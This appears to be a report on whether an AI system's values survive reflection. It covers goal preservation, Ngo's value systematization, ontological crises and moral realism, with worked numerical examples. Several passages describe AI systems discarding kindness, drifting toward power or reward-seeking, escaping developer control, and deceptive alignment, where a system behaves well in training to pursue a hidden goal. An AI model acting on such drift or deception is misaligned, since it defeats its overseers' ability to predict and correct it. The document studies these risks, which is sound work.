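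This objection seems right about an agent that is inconsistent throughout, but weaker against one with only a few inconsistent preferences. If the system with three projects consistently wants computing time for other things, it has a reason to stop switching. People with a few inconsistent preferences do not act as though they valued everything equally, and some of them do make their preferences more consistent.

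Yudkowsky and Soares make a more practical argument, close to Omohundro's, that conflicts waste resources almost any agent could use. They add that training a system to use scarce resources efficiently tends to make its preferences consistent. A system could end up with 200 strange drives, such as a taste for a peculiar kind of symmetry and another for code that uses little memory, and still combine them into a single score. But training can remove only the conflicts that cause waste during training, so the system would be left to resolve any that first appear afterwards.

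An agent can have a strong reason to be coherent without having a reason to remove any of its drives. If it wants both to finish tasks and to be kind, it can set a rate for trading one against the other, as Omohundro's machine does with chess and checkers, and keep both. If it wants to be kind for its own sake, the argument for goal preservation implies that it would refuse to delete its kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to assume a system in which it is not yet settled which drives are terminal values. This reasonably describes many people, who could not say whether they want money for its own sake.

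### A worked example of path dependence

The following example was invented for this report. An AI system has drives to complete tasks (weight 4), to be kind (weight 3) and to satisfy its curiosity (weight 2). Kindness and curiosity support each other, perhaps because the system learns what people need by being curious about them, but both slow its work. The system uses a weighted vote to decide whether to remove a drive. In a vote on removing kindness or curiosity, the weight of task completion counts in favour, and the weights of the other two drives count against.

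With all three drives present, the vote on removing kindness is 4 in favour and 3 + 2 = 5 against, so kindness stays. The vote on curiosity comes out the same way.

Suppose that before the vote, the developers replaced the system's curiosity with a value-of-information calculation, as a routine way to save computing time. The calculation is only a tool, so it has no weight in the vote. The system now votes 4 to 3 to remove kindness. The developers did not intend to affect its kindness, and their change might have passed every test they ran at the time.

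If the system follows its strongest drive instead of holding a vote, it keeps completion and immediately removes the other two drives. The table adds two procedures. In one, the system removes a drive only if at least two thirds of the total weight favours removal. In the other, it removes nothing and divides its effort in proportion to the weights.

| Procedure | All three drives present | Curiosity already replaced |
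|---|---|---|
| Majority of the weight | Keeps both, 5 to 4 | Removes kindness, 4 to 3 |
| Two thirds needed for removal | Keeps both | Keeps kindness, since 4 out of 7 is only 57% |
| Strongest drive decides | Removes both | Removes kindness |
| Effort divided by weight | Keeps both, with 33% of effort on kindness | Keeps kindness, with 43% of effort on it |

To predict whether the system would stay kind, a developer would need to know how it resolves conflicts and what had happened to it beforehand, as well as exactly how large all three weights are.

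### How often the procedure matters

The vote is close with these weights, so small accidents decide the outcome. If kindness had a weight of 5, it would survive the vote with or without curiosity, and it would be in charge if the strongest drive decided.

To see how often an accident matters, suppose the three weights are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the system uses the majority vote. Half the time, kindness outweighs completion and survives whether or not curiosity is lost. One time in six, completion outweighs the other two combined, and kindness is lost either way. In the remaining third of cases, kindness survives only if curiosity is still there to add its weight.

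In this simple model, what happens to one drive usually does not determine what happens to another. But a real system might have many conflicts. If it had ten, each with an independent one-in-three chance of depending on an accident, the chance that none of them did would be (2/3)^10, or about 2%. It would be very hard to predict everything the system ended up valuing, even though most of its conflicts would have been resolved the same way whatever accidents occurred. People living with such a system would care mostly about a few of its values, such as whether it wants them alive.

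Random weights are a convenient assumption, and real drives might be much more lopsided or closely matched. Soares does not estimate how often the procedure matters. He admits that his specific examples are implausible, and uses them to argue more generally that small differences in how an agent reflects can produce large differences in what it does. The examples support this as a possibility, but finding out how common it is would require observing agents that actually reflect on their goals and change them.

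### Whether kindness is especially exposed

Soares gives several reasons to think kindness in particular would be lost. Like curiosity, it serves a purpose that an agent could achieve in other ways. He argues that people have it because it helped their ancestors form alliances and have more children. An agent could also win allies by building up a record of honesty, by making its thoughts easy for others to inspect, or by merging with them completely.

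A system might also be kind only in certain circumstances. Soares imagines one that is kind to specific people but recommends ruthless choices when it thinks abstractly about game theory, the mathematics of how agents should act when outcomes depend on each other's choices. On reflection, it might decide to follow the theory and remove its kindness. Another system might be kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When it notices that it feels nothing for people it can't see, it could extend its kindness to them or conclude that the feeling was a quirk and drop it.

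An agent could also get many details of kindness wrong. If it adopts other people's goals, it has to decide how far to adopt them, how long to be patient, and how to protect itself from people who only pretend to cooperate. If it made these decisions very differently from a human, it might keep something it called kindness that nobody else would recognise as kindness.

Most of this applies equally to drives that nobody wants an AI system to have. A drive to complete tasks might respond only to tasks with a deadline, and a good planner could finish its work without any such urge, so on reflection the system might drop that drive as easily as it might drop kindness. Soares's stronger point is that a good outcome for people requires one rather specific value to survive, while a bad outcome doesn't require any particular value to replace it. That is a reason to be unsure that kindness will last,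 but it doesn't make its loss likely.

In one of Soares's own examples, by contrast, a person greatly enjoys sneering at a rival group but has a slight doubt about it. On reflection he gives up the habit and becomes kinder, although the pleasure was much stronger than the doubt. Soares uses the case to show that an agent's strongest drive need not prevail. In this report's terms, a weak second-order preference overrode a strong first-order one.

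If second-order preferences decide the outcome, it depends on which ones an AI system has. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't want to care about it either. They accept that wiser people may tend to choose reconciliation over spite, but they attribute this to motives that people share. There are exceptions even among people. A serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably just become more dangerous. They suggest that the conflict in an AI system might be between whatever leads it to encourage a user's delusions and whatever leads it to state falsehoods as facts, and that the system would have to settle it using other drives that were equally strange.

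The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic and was speaking for himself, doubts that the drives would be so strange. In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), he points out that developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so human ideas of good and bad can shape the models' goals. Natural selection, by contrast, worked on animals that had no concept of genetic fitness and so could not have adopted it as a goal. He adds that producing AI assistants that behave reasonably well has not been very hard so far, and that people who count the assistants' failures as evidence should also count their successes.

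Carlsmith's point may extend to second-order preferences, because the same writing is full of people who wish they were kinder. But a model could learn about that wish without acquiring it, and asking the model is not a good way to find out whether it has. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it replied that it wanted to understand context better over time. They gave the answer little weight, because language models will also say they are hungry.

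In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith also argues that strange drives might be good enough. Image-recognition models classify pictures in somewhat inhuman ways, and altered images that would not fool a person can fool them, but the models can still be reliable enough to use, even on unfamiliar pictures. This gives some reason to expect that a system with strange drives will behave well in new situations. It is weaker evidence about reflection, since an image model does not examine its own categories and decide to replace them. Carlsmith takes up that problem in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, where he argues that AI systems will need both the ability and the disposition to extend human concepts to new cases in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

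Shard theorists, who think that training could give a system something like human care for others, also reject Soares's conclusion about kindness.

### Hanson's objection

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would apply equally to any human descendants who had changed. As he summarises it, nobody can tell from a mind's training what it will want once it is powerful, so people should expect a powerful AI system to want something else and to kill them for it. Great-great-grandchildren shaped by new cultures, he replies, would also be far more powerful than anyone alive now and have values that nobody today can predict. If the argument were sound, people would have to prevent them from existing too. Hanson had been making a similar point since at least 2012, when he wrote in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*,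 a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that their concerns depended little on how artificial humanity's descendants would be.

He considers two ways AI systems might differ from human descendants. AI systems might change faster, but he answers that culture changes quickly too, and that the number of events those creatures experience matters more than the number of years. People's desires might also be less pliable than those of AI systems, but he thinks culture makes people very pliable.

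In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith raises the same objection to the argument about reflection. He quotes Soares's description of the first AI minds as a tangle of makeshift parts whose behaviour will depend on how they resolve their internal tensions, and observes that human minds fit this description too. Yudkowsky's explanation of the danger also applies equally to people. He argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals, so an agent that reflects could settle on any of many consistent sets of values.

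Carlsmith's example compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups of philosophers have similar bodies and cultures, and often similar habits of thought. But with unlimited power to carry out their theories, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Some people hope that everyone would agree after enough reflection, which Carlsmith calls a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. He still thinks many people would use such power far better than an AI system with alien goals would.

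Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply is that they don't object to descendants who change. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that a future locked into 21st-century values would be dystopian, and that humanity should build superintelligent AI someday. They want people to guide the change with much more understanding than anyone has now. A comment under Hanson's essay makes the same point about car engines. Most ways of putting iron together do not produce a working engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, but an engineer who knows what she is doing can improve the design.

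This answers the charge that the argument condemns all change. It explains less convincingly why human values have lasted as well as they have, because nobody planned most of the cultural change of the past thousand years. If people today would still recognise much of what their ancestors cared about, shared biology is probably a large part of the reason. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, since they think AI systems lack human motives by default. But they do not say how much two minds must have in common before we can expect their values to stay close, which is what Carlsmith asks.

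The parallel could also be a reason to worry about both cases. A contribution to *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* points out that earlier generations would not have endorsed value drift (a gradual change in the values that people or AI systems act on) in their descendants either.

Hanson also suspects that a mind's training offers some evidence of what it will want later. Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's essay, argues that the human taste for ice cream and artificial sweeteners was predictable, because animals need ways to detect useful food and a limited detector will also respond to new things that resemble it. Erich Grunewald replies that this reasoning works for simple cases but would not have predicted poetry, comedy or monasticism. Both may be right, since Lieder's reasoning covers how a detector responds to something new, while monks have also decided which of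 their desires to live by. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such decisions to be the hardest part to predict.

In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo quotes Maarten Boudry's comparison of AI systems with dogs. Breeders made most dogs friendly by controlling which ones reproduced, and developers still control which AI systems they build and release. Boudry defines animals that escape this control as feral. An AI system that chose its own changes would have escaped its developers' control in much the same way.

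Hanson expects there may be a long period in which people can respond to what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they like. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system that began to reflect could undo its developers' progress in an afternoon. If reflection is slow and visible, developers could step in when they see a system about to discard its kindness, and failing to predict this would matter much less.

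## The view that values become simpler and broader

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an agent to settle its conflicts in ways that nobody can foresee. Richard Ngo thinks the direction of change is easier to predict. In *Value systematization*, he argues that an intelligent agent may come to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. The agent may still act on the old values much of the time, but it no longer holds them for their own sake.

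### The parallel with scientific theories

Ngo starts with how beliefs change. Physicists now treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists explain most animal behaviour as traits that helped animals pass on their genes. In both fields, a simpler theory replaced a set of separate beliefs and also covered new cases. Similarly, a colleague's odd behaviour can suddenly make sense when someone mentions that he wants a promotion.

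Neural networks sometimes make a comparable jump, which researchers call grokking. After a network has stopped improving on its training examples, further training eventually makes it much better at examples it has never seen. The usual explanation is that training favours simple solutions, which tend to work in new cases too. Ngo's shortest summary of his idea is "grokking values".

Scientists balance the simplicity of a theory against its fit with the data. An agent revising its values has no data to fit, so in Ngo's account it balances simplicity against preserving its existing values and goals, which he calls conservatism. This weakens the parallel with science, because an experiment can refute a theory that is too simple, while the closest equivalent for a value that is too simple is that the agent's earlier self would have disliked it.

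Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. A utilitarian starts with much the same moral intuitions as other people, such as that lying and stealing are wrong, but comes to care mainly about total welfare and keeps the other rules only so far as they promote it. She has an answer when two of her old rules conflict, but she has to accept conclusions that most people reject. Ngo therefore thinks utilitarianism attracts mainly people who care far more about simplicity than about preserving their existing values. One commenter on the essay calls utilitarianism a failed attempt at systematization because it gives up too much of what people originally valued.

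Other examples depart less from the original values, which remain recognisable within the new ones. People extend their concern for themselves and those around them to a much wider circle. Someone with many separate worries about damage to nature becomes an environmentalist. A girl who wanted to win every board game grows up to want large achievements.

Ngo also cites moral foundations theory, which identifies five foundations of morality. Many Westerners give priority to preventing harm and treat the other four as means to it, so they are less likely to condemn disgusting acts that hurt nobody. A commenter adds evidence from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who read people stories about such acts. Of his twelve groups, only students at the University of Pennsylvania had a majority (73%) who tolerated the act in one of the most disgusting stories. Working-class adults a few blocks away were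 often baffled that he wanted reasons at all. This suggests that the habit of systematizing comes partly from education and culture, not from intelligence alone.

People also systematize some parts of their lives much more than others. Someone who loves olives and hates anchovies rarely looks for a principle that would explain both. Ngo therefore warns against generalizing from human morality, and thinks AI systems may systematize their values much less than people do.

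### The trade-off with numbers

The following example is the author's own. An agent has five separate rules: be honest, keep promises, be kind, be fair, and be loyal to friends. It can keep them all. It can adopt one broad value, people's welfare, in place of four of them and keep loyalty as a remainder. Or it can care about welfare alone. It scores each option as

score = complexity + k × departure from earlier values

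and chooses the lowest score. The number k measures how conservative the agent is.

| Option | Complexity | Departure | Score at k = 0.25 | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep five rules | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| Welfare plus loyalty | 2 | 1 | 2.25 | **3** | 6 |
| Welfare alone | 1 | 3 | **1.75** | 4 | 13 |

Welfare alone beats welfare plus loyalty when 1 + 3k is less than 2 + k, that is, when k is below 0.5. The five rules beat welfare plus loyalty when 5 is less than 2 + k, that is, when k is above 3. Between 0.5 and 3, the agent adopts the broad value and keeps loyalty. An agent with k = 1 could become twice as conservative and still make the same choice, but an agent whose k fell from 0.51 to 0.49 would drop loyalty.

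The formula doesn't include intelligence, so greater intelligence makes an agent's values simpler only if it lowers k, increases the penalty for complexity, or improves the options. The last seems the most natural. Suppose a more intelligent agent finds a better account of welfare, one that explains why loyalty matters and so departs from the agent's earlier values by 1.5 instead of 3. Caring about welfare alone now scores 1 + 1.5k, which is the lowest score whenever k is below 2. An agent with k = 1 would switch to it without having become any less conservative.

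Nobody knows how to measure these quantities in a real network. The amount by which the network's weights have changed would be a poor measure of departure, because a small change could turn honesty from a terminal value into an instrumental one. Ngo suggests several sources of conservatism: training changes a network in small steps, its earlier layers may be harder to change than its later ones, and developers may want its behaviour to be steady. Training also favours simple solutions, and developers often add methods that strengthen this tendency. If developers rewarded a system for accurately describing its intentions before it acted, it might come to prefer intentions that are easy to describe.

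It is also unclear what should count towards a value's complexity. A value may take few words to state but a lot of calculation to apply, as when a utilitarian tries to work out the effects of a law. Ngo replies that a utilitarian can work out useful rules once and then follow them in most cases. He accepts that simpler values might still require a more complicated picture of the world, and leaves this problem open.

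### Benevolence or power from the same beginnings

Ngo expects the first AI systems with general, human-like abilities to acquire values connected to whatever earned them reward in training. Users would approve of some of these values, such as honesty and obedience. They would approve of others, such as curiosity or a wish for more tools, only in certain contexts. Training could also mistakenly reward values such as appearing trustworthy or stockpiling resources. He thinks such a system would behave acceptably at first, because a sudden betrayal would conflict with many of its values at once.

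It might later combine these values in quite different ways. The table gives five of his possibilities.

| Earlier values | Broader value that could replace them |
|---|---|
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what the human would have wanted in some idealised setting |
| Emotional connections with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
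| Curiosity, access to more tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Obedience, appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |

A single system could start with all the values in the left-hand column. Obedience appears there twice, and could become part of a desire to serve people's considered wishes or part of a desire for reward. Ngo gives no rule for predicting which combination would prevail, and says systematization seems hard to predict or detect. So even if he is right that values become simpler, a developer would not know whether to expect benevolence or a drive for power.

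Ngo gives a reason to doubt that a system would settle on reward. Reward is well defined during training, but it is unclear what pursuing it would mean afterwards. He expects further systematization to favour values that apply in more situations. Paul Christiano has suggested that a system could learn to care about reward only in the episodes that its developers use for training. Ngo thinks this goal has too many unclear cases to be stable.

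A commenter doubts that a system would come to want power for its own sake, because human political movements seek power in order to help people or change institutions. Ngo answers that a system's terminal goals will probably be related to what training rewarded, which is likely to include gathering tools and resources. A system could seek power under either account, but the accounts differ on whether it would stop once it had enough to achieve its other goals.

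Developers might not see the change happen. Ngo compares the system to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what she wants only after winning. In the same way, a system might not systematize its values until it met a situation unlike anything in training. Good behaviour could also become a means to something else while looking exactly as it did before. Ngo gives the example of a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, and starts lying whenever it is useful. He uses this example against shard theorists, who describe an agent's values as separate parts that negotiate with each other. He is sympathetic to that picture, but points out that the negotiations could leave some parts with almost no power.

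### How a leftover value can disappear

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. For example, developers might take a system that has learned to want resources in general and train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money would then earn the same reward as wanting resources. If wanting money is simpler for the network to represent, the broader value may disappear. Similarly, people who start out wanting to do good in general sometimes end up caring mainly about one cause.

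Concretization can complete the simplification that systematization begins. If an agent combines all but one of its values into a single broad value, the leftover value accounts for a disproportionate share of the remaining complexity, and Ngo thinks the agent might discard it. In the example with five rules, loyalty accounts for one fifth of the complexity at the start and half of it after the agent combines the other four rules into welfare.

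A larger share does not by itself change the agent's choice in that example, because dropping loyalty saves one unit either way. The choice may change if the agent measures departure from its current values and has got used to putting welfare first. At the start, the agent preferred welfare plus loyalty, which scored 3, to welfare alone, which scored 4. Suppose that after the first step it counts dropping loyalty as a departure of only 0.5. At k = 1, keeping loyalty then scores 2 and dropping it scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent now prefers welfare alone.

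An agent may also delete a value that never affects its choices. A commenter imagines a psychopath who loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. Doing so would lose him both money and power, so he never acts on the urge and may as well train himself out of it. This resembles Bostrom's case of an agent that deletes part of its goals to save storage. Such a deletion is safe only if circumstances do not change. If the man could later kill without being caught, whether he had deleted the urge could determine whether he kills.

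Concretization could also help developers. Some researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only so it can pursue a different goal later. Until then, the hidden goal hardly affects what the system does. Ngo suggests that it might be simpler for the network to value the good behaviour directly, in which case training could gradually remove the hidden goal.

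### When a better picture of the world leaves a value without an object

So far, the agent has chosen among values while its picture of the world stayed the same. But an agent that learns more may discover that something it values doesn't exist, or doesn't exist in the form it imagined. An agent's ontology is its account of what exists and how those things behave. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for the problem of an agent whose goals no longer make sense in its new ontology.

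Suppose an agent knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects. Its goal refers to things its new model may not contain, so it has to translate the goal before it can plan.

De Blanc proposes a function, φ, that matches each state in the new model to one or more states in the old one, with a probability for each match. The utility of a new state is then

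new utility(s) = Σ P(old state, given s) × old utility(old state)

To find φ, a program looks for matches that let each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts. Both models should also predict similar observations.

He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best match the program found was:

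| Place in the new model | Match in the old model | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which seems sensible. The right result would be less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left. Using the same matches, it would now give the second place a utility of 1 and the middle place, which it hadn't known existed, a utility of about 0.5.

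The program also reached different solutions from different random starting points, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. An agent that accepted the first solution it found might translate its goal differently each time. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. A designer could avoid translating the goal by defining it in terms of what the agent senses, such as a reward signal, because the possible sensations stay the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, and the agent might tamper with the signal.

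People face similar problems. Suppose a man tends his family's shrine to please his ancestors' spirits, then stops believing in spirits. He could abandon the shrine, tend it for its own sake, or try to do what his ancestors would have wanted. All three are consistent with everything he now believes, and his old value does not determine which he should choose. Abandoning the shrine is probably the simplest option, and tending it the most conservative. Ngo makes the related point that values are simple only relative to what an agent already believes. For example, doing what God wants is an odd thing to value for someone who doesn't believe in any god.

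Many changes of ontology do no such damage. Physics students rarely lose their taste in music when they study quantum mechanics, perhaps because they keep their everyday picture of the world and use the new one only where they need it. There is also some reason to expect concepts to survive in more intelligent minds. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions that guarantee one agent's concepts can be translated into another's, and shows that if the conditions hold approximately, so does the guarantee. It also notes that people understand one another's language and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise. This makes it more likely that an AI system could keep a goal about trees, but it is harder to say whether loyalty or dignity would meet the conditions.

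The wiki entry *ontological crisis* mentions that after a failed translation, an AI system might lose its ability to understand the world, and so pose no threat. It could also re-evaluate its preferences and become dangerous, and its developers might not notice until it did harm.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor concludes more generally from such cases that real agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that intelligence does not affect. She calls this the obliqueness thesis. She therefore rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence with no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal itself. She also rejects the opposite view, that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goals. She expects values to change as intelligence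 increases, but not to converge fully.

One of Taylor's reasons is that reflection reveals similarities people had overlooked. People may believe that their identity depends on the particular atoms in their bodies, then decide after more thought that an identical arrangement of other atoms would be just as much them. They now care about something they didn't before. Taylor finds it hard to describe this as a new belief added to fixed values.

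Another reason comes from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. With more computing time, the probabilities for provable statements approach certainty. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, and two versions of the method can give them different probabilities forever. These probabilities resemble values in that intelligent agents may go on disagreeing about them. But they still change with further calculation as they become consistent with one another, and it is hard to know in advance which statements can be neither proved nor refuted. So the method offers no clean way to identify a part that would stay the same with more thinking.

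Taylor also argues that the same behaviour can fit several combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose one woman thinks rain is 20% likely and dislikes getting soaked by 10 units, while another thinks it is 40% likely and dislikes it by 5. Both expect to lose 2 units by leaving their umbrellas at home, so both will take one whenever they dislike carrying it by less than that. An observer couldn't tell from this choice which of them minds getting soaked more. Taylor considers this argument weaker than her observation that simple agents tend to be far from coherent and very intelligent ones close to it. Each woman could still have a definite belief and a definite dislike, and an observer could tell the two apart by asking how likely they think rain is.

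If Taylor is right, preserving goals is harder than it looked. The chess player in Everitt's model could protect its utility function because the function was a separate part of the player. An agent whose values are mixed up with its concepts would have to decide which concepts to freeze, and freezing them could stop it from learning. Taylor allows that someone might still build a superintelligent system with separable values, and says she would change her mind about the argument from ontology if someone found a satisfactory way to translate old goals into new models. Her rough guess is that intelligence nearly determines values, but she admits she can't say exactly what quantity she is guessing.

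### Whether anything would push an agent to simplify

The main objection to Ngo comes from a commenter on the essay and resembles the argument for goal preservation. If an agent values X, Y and Z for their own sake, it has no reason to start valuing a simpler W that would have produced all three. It might use W as a shortcut when it has to decide quickly, but it would keep checking that W still led to X, Y and Z. It would replace them with W only if it preferred simplicity strongly enough to override them, and the commenter adds that the simplest option would be to have no values.

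The commenter offers another explanation of what Ngo observes. An agent reasons about the world at several levels, from individual people to whole societies. If it loves Alice and Bob and begins to plan at the level of a national economy, it will come to care about the economy because they both live in it. An ideal agent would remember that the economy was only a means, but people forget, and after years of thinking about economies they may care about prosperity for its own sake. On this account, human systematization is largely value drift caused by poor memory, and a more intelligent agent might do less of it.

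Ngo agrees that this happens, but thinks it matters more that agents revise concepts that don't quite make sense. Before Darwin, people noticed that animals were well suited to their surroundings, but their idea of fitness was vague and mixed with theology. Darwin's theory changed the idea itself, because people realised that the old one had not quite made sense. Ngo thinks the same is true of values such as honesty, which leave many cases undecided until a person has some broader principle. An agent can keep such values as they are, but they will still leave it without guidance in many situations. He expects highly capable minds to notice such problems in their thinking and correct them.

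The commenter then gives the example of an agent that wants a certain gear to turn once a minute, and says that finding out what the whole machine does will not change that wish. Ngo replies that the gear might repair itself by replacing its atoms, until it was no longer clear what counted as the same gear. "The gear that moves the piston" might then be a simpler thing to care about. The commenter answers that such an agent has only learned what it valued all along. An observer may be unable to tell whether the agent changed its value or discovered it, but the difference matters for Ngo's theory, because an agent that merely discovered its value did not need a drive for simplicity.

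Ngo's reply gives an agent a reason to settle unclear cases, but the agent can settle them without adopting a simpler value. One commenter asks why it shouldn't just follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people often do. Another suggests that it could add an exception, such as "keep promises, unless someone would be badly hurt". Chess players learn in a similar way. Beginners memorise how much each piece is worth, and experts learn more and more exceptions that depend on the position. Someone replied that every exception in chess serves one simple aim, winning the game, but it is disputed whether an agent's values have any such aim behind them.

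The commenter who raised the main objection also suggests adding the conflicting values together as two utility functions, much as Omohundro's machine weighs chess against checkers. Ngo answers that this moves the problem to the choice of weights. Many people would pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people to one, but would refuse to push a man in front of it to save the five. They may also say that using a lever instead of their hands makes no moral difference. Small changes in the weights would change the verdict, and the values don't determine the weights.

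This seems right, but a single broad value doesn't remove the difficulty either. Someone who replaces her rules with "maximise welfare" has to decide how much one person's pain counts against another's pleasure, and small changes in that decision can also change which action she judges best. Ngo makes a good case that intelligent agents will want their values to cover more situations. The claim that they will do this by making those values simpler has less support, and whether it holds depends on how much the agent cares about simplicity.

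### Why the goals might not become absurdly simple

Ngo says that systematization, taken to an extreme, could produce a squiggle maximizer, a term based on a scenario of Yudkowsky's. This is an AI system whose only goal is to make as many copies as possible of some tiny molecular shape. Ngo gives two reasons to doubt this outcome.

One reason is conservatism. A system that began with goals related to its training tasks would find molecular squiggles alien and undesirable, and would hesitate to change so radically. Ngo expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than people, if anything. Human brains are small and learn from relatively little data, so they need to simplify more. An artificial network has more room to keep a long list of values. This reason is weaker if a system judges each change only by its values at the time, since it might then reach squiggles through many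 small steps, as the agent with five rules did.

The other reason is that tiny physical shapes may not be the simplest things to value. Even a superintelligent system would think about the world at many scales, with concepts for people and institutions as well as molecules. Given those concepts, a goal such as maximising power might be about as simple as maximising the number of tiny shapes, and much closer to what the system valued before. Ngo thinks human flourishing might be nearly as simple a goal. He agrees that the whole theory is speculative.

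## The view that greater intelligence corrects values

Ngo's theory predicts that values become simpler, but simpler values need not be better. On a more hopeful view, an agent that learns more and reasons more carefully will tend to replace bad values with good ones. If so, an agent that has grown wiser is usually right when it judges one of its old preferences foolish.

Everyday changes of mind give this view some support. A man wants revenge on a neighbour for poisoning his dog, then learns that the dog drank antifreeze in the man's own garage. A woman who looks down on people with a certain accent realises she has no reason for it that she would accept from anyone else, and is ashamed. The man has only corrected a belief about his neighbour, but the woman has changed something closer to a terminal value. She would still describe the change as correcting a mistake, and few people would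 advise her to return to her old attitude.

People also understand their own preferences less well than they think. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an experiment in which men saw photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Very few noticed the switch, and some praised the woman's smile even though the woman they had chosen looked solemn. If people can defend a preference they never had, more self-knowledge could presumably improve their actual preferences.

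Muehlhauser and Helm also cite evidence that the human brain values options in at least two ways. One system repeats whatever worked before, and the other predicts consequences. They suggest that people's inconsistent choices may come partly from the older, habitual system, and that people who understood this would endorse only the predictive one. This would explain why a wiser person keeps her wish to quit smoking over her habit of lighting a cigarette after dinner. It doesn't show that the preferences she keeps are good, since people also predict consequences when they plan to harm someone.

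### Whether reason can discover what is good

The most ambitious version of the view relies on moral realism, which holds that some moral claims are true, such as the claim that it is wrong to torture babies for fun. Most realists add that such claims would be true whatever anyone thought of them. The argument has four premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. Reasoning can discover them.
3. A more intelligent agent reasons better, so it will discover more of them.
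4. An agent that knows what is good will be moved to pursue it.

Realists often defend the second premise by comparing morality with mathematics. Nobody can see or touch a prime number, but people have proved that there are infinitely many. Realists argue that an AI system intelligent enough to take over the world would know a great deal of mathematics, so it would be strange if it could not work out that suffering is bad. One weakness of the comparison is that someone who denies a theorem will contradict herself if she follows her reasoning far enough, but someone who cares only about her own family may never contradict herself.

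Even if an intelligent agent discovered all moral truths, it would act on them only if the fourth premise were also true. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Response to nostalgebraist* points out that moral realism doesn't include that premise. A psychopath can agree that something is wrong and not care. Another commenter recalls a much stronger thesis from a writer called Roko, that almost all beings with enough computing power and scientific knowledge would agree on what state the universe ought to be in and would help to bring it about. People who expect a superintelligent AI system to become good by itself need something close to Roko's thesis, not just ordinary moral realism.

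Defenders of the fourth premise usually appeal to what it means to be rational. A fully rational person, they say, would not be indifferent to agony just because it will happen on a Tuesday, and would likewise see that happiness is more worth pursuing than paperclips. Bostrom replied that an agent could lack this kind of rationality and still plan superbly. The two sides largely agree about what a fully rational agent would do, but disagree about whether getting better at planning and prediction would make a system fully rational.

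The second premise also has problems. *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection* (Hayward, 2017) examines the kind of realism on which moral truths have no causal effects and so cannot have guided the evolution of people's moral beliefs. The philosopher Sharon Street concludes that, if this realism is right, those beliefs are probably mostly false. Hayward thinks this goes too far. If morality has something to do with helping one another, evolution can explain why people have some true moral beliefs, because helping one another was useful. But natural selection would also have favoured nepotism and worked against concern for global justice. He concludes that people begin reflecting with a mixture of true and false moral beliefs.

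Reflection would then have to separate true moral beliefs from false ones by making them coherent, but Hayward sees no reason why moral truths of this kind should fit together. Suppose a father believes that he must save his own child first, and also that every child's life matters equally. In a burning school he can't act on both beliefs. He can make his views coherent by giving up either one, and coherence does not determine which is false. Both might be true, and then giving up either would mean giving up a truth. Hayward suggests that when people call a more coherent moral view "better", they may mean that it is more useful or easier to live with.

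He aims his argument at one kind of realism and offers it to the others only as a challenge. If he is right, two intelligent agents that began with different values could both reflect perfectly and never agree. Even agreement would be weak evidence that they had found the truth, since learning from similar text can lead two language models to share values.

### Learning where a value came from

An agent may also give up a value after learning its origin. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. According to these arguments,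 people's values are unjustified because they were shaped by natural selection, which does not track moral truth.

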